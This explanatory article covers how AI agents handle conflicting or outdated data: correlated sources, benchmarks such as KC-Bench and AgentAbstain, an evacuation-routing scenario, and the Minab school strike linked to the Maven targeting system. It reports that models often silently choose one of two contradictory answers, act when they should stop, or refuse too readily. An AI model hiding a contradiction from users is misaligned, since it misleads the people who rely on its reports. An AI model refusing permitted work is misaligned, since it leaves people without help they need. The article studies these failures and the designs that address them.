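If two websites each show the wrong price 10% of the time and their errors are independent, both are wrong only 1% of the time, and even then they would often show different prices. If both copy the supplier's price list, they always agree, so their agreement is no further evidence that the price is right. Many sources fall in between. If the websites share a feed that is wrong 5% of the time, and their own errors bring each site's error rate to 10%, both are wrong about 5% of the time.

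*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) proposes a check of this kind for agents that run computer networks. The system would test whether performance figures, records of individual requests and written logs are consistent with each other. The paper warns that related sensors can agree and still be wrong. It also recommends labelling each reading with its origin, its uncertainty and how much of the system it covers. Without the origin, the wholesaler can't tell which row of the table applies.

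The table also shows that an agent that refuses to act when sources conflict would stop on 18 of 100 orders if the sources are independent. If each one takes €2 of Ben's time to settle, the total cost is €36. The number of wrong prices falls from ten to one, so the rule saves money if a wrong price costs more than €4 on average and Ben can find out which source is right. With two copies, the rule never stops an order, so the data look perfect.

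### What agents do with a contradiction

By default, models often pick one version of conflicting information and don't mention the other. *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) placed two contradictory answers to the same question in about 1,000 words of text. Almost every reply gave only one answer. The prompt had asked for only a name, which discourages explanations, but the models still didn't mention most contradictions when the researchers removed that request.

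*KC-Bench* (Lyu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that also had to act. In 74 of its tasks, a contact had an expired record and a current one, and the user asked for the expired one. The agent had to compare the contact list with the history before it sent anything. Human reviewers checked the results, and the success rates of nine models ranged from 23% to 80%. In some of the failures, the agent used an obsolete contact.

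Gemini 3 Flash had the best score on these tasks but succeeded in only 7% of another group, in which the user made a false statement about the world. Skill at handling one kind of contradiction is therefore a weak predictor of skill at handling another. Each model tried each task once, so the results don't show how consistent each model is.

A test of this kind also has to penalise agents that refuse too readily. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 263 pairs of nearly identical tasks. In each pair, the agent should carry out one task and refuse or ask a question in the other. An agent that always acts or always refuses therefore gets no pair right.

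Conflicting evidence was the hardest of the eight categories. In one example, a file's description gave its version as 2024, while the official register gave 2025. Each test pair combined a valid task with one where the model should have stopped. On average, 17 models got 28% of the pairs in this category right, and the best, Claude Opus 4.7, got 40%. The models usually did the valid task but failed to stop on the other. In the three categories where the problem emerged during the work, a tool result had already contained the warning sign in 74% of the failures. The models date from May 2026 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

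Some contradictions cannot be settled by checking. In *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026), the right response was to recognise this and seek more information, but the models mainly struggled with asking for clarification.

This is a reason for the wholesaler to compare sources in ordinary code, so that the model can't silently choose between them. If `get_price` finds €7.50 in one feed and €8.50 in another, it can return "conflict" with both prices and their times, and `place_order` can stay blocked until a planner has chosen one.

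### Emergency management: when refusing is dangerous

Emergency managers use the term "common operating picture" for a shared display that combines information from many agencies. *Emergency Management of Tomorrow Research* (Barr, Lesperance and colleagues, 2025), a Pacific Northwest National Laboratory report for the US Department of Homeland Security, describes practice as far from this ideal, with separate systems leaving gaps in communication, data sharing and resource allocation. Practitioners want live feeds, maps and AI in one place, available to every local and state government.

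The report profiles technologies that might help, including provenance records, live data intake and ways to handle missing or degraded data. These are proposals based on exercises and discussions with practitioners, not evidence that agents improve decisions in a disaster.

Suppose an agent plans evacuation bus routes using a county display that shows river levels from automatic gauges and road closures that police enter by hand. At two in the afternoon, the flood destroys a gauge's transmitter, and the display keeps showing its last reading of 2.1 metres. The road beside the river still appears open because nobody has had time to mark it closed. Both sources indicate that the road is safe, so the agent sends a bus along it.

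An age limit of ten minutes would catch the dead gauge. But sensors fail most often when conditions are worst, so an agent that refused to plan with any old reading might stop working in the middle of the evacuation. Unlike the wholesaler's order, an evacuation can't wait until the afternoon. Here the agent should keep proposing routes, mark each one that depends on an old reading, and leave the decision to a coordinator who can radio a driver near the river. This gives people more work at the busiest time, so the display has to put the few readings that affect a route first.

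### Military decision support

Military headquarters combine even more feeds. The US military's Maven Smart System, built by Palantir, brings satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals into one interface to help staff identify, rank and process possible targets. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) reports that the system includes Anthropic's Claude model, which ranks targets by importance.

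*Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), gives the best-known figure about Maven, which is that 20 people at the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps did targeting work in 2022 that had taken 2,000 in 2003. This figure doesn't measure how often the result was right. The paper also finds that the main obstacle to wider use is access to data, much of which individual units keep in their own spreadsheets and slides. Until someone copies those files into the system or connects them to it, they can differ from what everyone else sees.

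On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war between the United States and Iran, American missiles struck a primary school in the Iranian city of Minab. Military Times, citing UN and Iranian officials, reports that at least 168 people died, more than 100 of them children under 12. The Pentagon has not released its full investigation, so the following account relies on what officials told reporters.

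The building had once stood inside a military compound. Satellite images showed walls between it and the compound by 2017, and a football pitch and playground markings by 2018, according to Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*. An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that this tool was not connected to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated the database, which dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on manual entry. Its replacement is years behind schedule.

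Some staff at US Central Command apparently expected Maven to identify old or conflicting intelligence, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*. But Maven could not compare the database with a note it never received. Palantir responded that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* stresses that available reporting doesn't establish that an AI system decided on the attack. Former officials blamed people and the outdated records those people had maintained.

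The case resembles that of the frozen warehouse scanner more than a malfunction of the model. If the later reviews started from the classification already in the database, they were more like copies of one source than independent checks. Speed also reduced the chance of finding the error. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and officials told reporters that this pace left less time for checks.

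CSET had warned in a separate report that sensor coverage and enemy deception can skew the data in such systems, and that users may trust the output too much. It recommended that commanders train and test operators, document failures, and set when, where and in what circumstances staff may use a system.

Promises about newer products mostly concern speed and traceability. According to Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, the Pentagon announced that a set of tools called Agent Network will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options "within seconds". The Pentagon says commanders will make every decision. A defence official outside the programme told the outlet that governing all the agents now in development will be nearly impossible. Neither statement includes a measurement of how often the options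 rest on outdated data.

Vannevar Labs, which sells software to defence analysts, describes agents that work inside an analyst's existing tools and link every claim to its source. The company presents this as a design principle and gives no test results. Such links would let a user check a claim quickly, but a link to the target database would have led to the same outdated entry on the Minab site. The link also has to show when somebody last observed the place.

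A Reuters investigation cited by Military Times found that the school had its own website and was active on social media, so an independent source did exist. Some targeting experts suggest automatically comparing targets with public maps and sending any mismatch to a person, The Decoder reports, and Palantir has since developed tools to recheck the intelligence behind a target. Investigating mismatches would take time. If the comparison flagged 5% of 1,000 targets, staff would have 50 sites to investigate in a day, and the strikes on those sites would have to wait.
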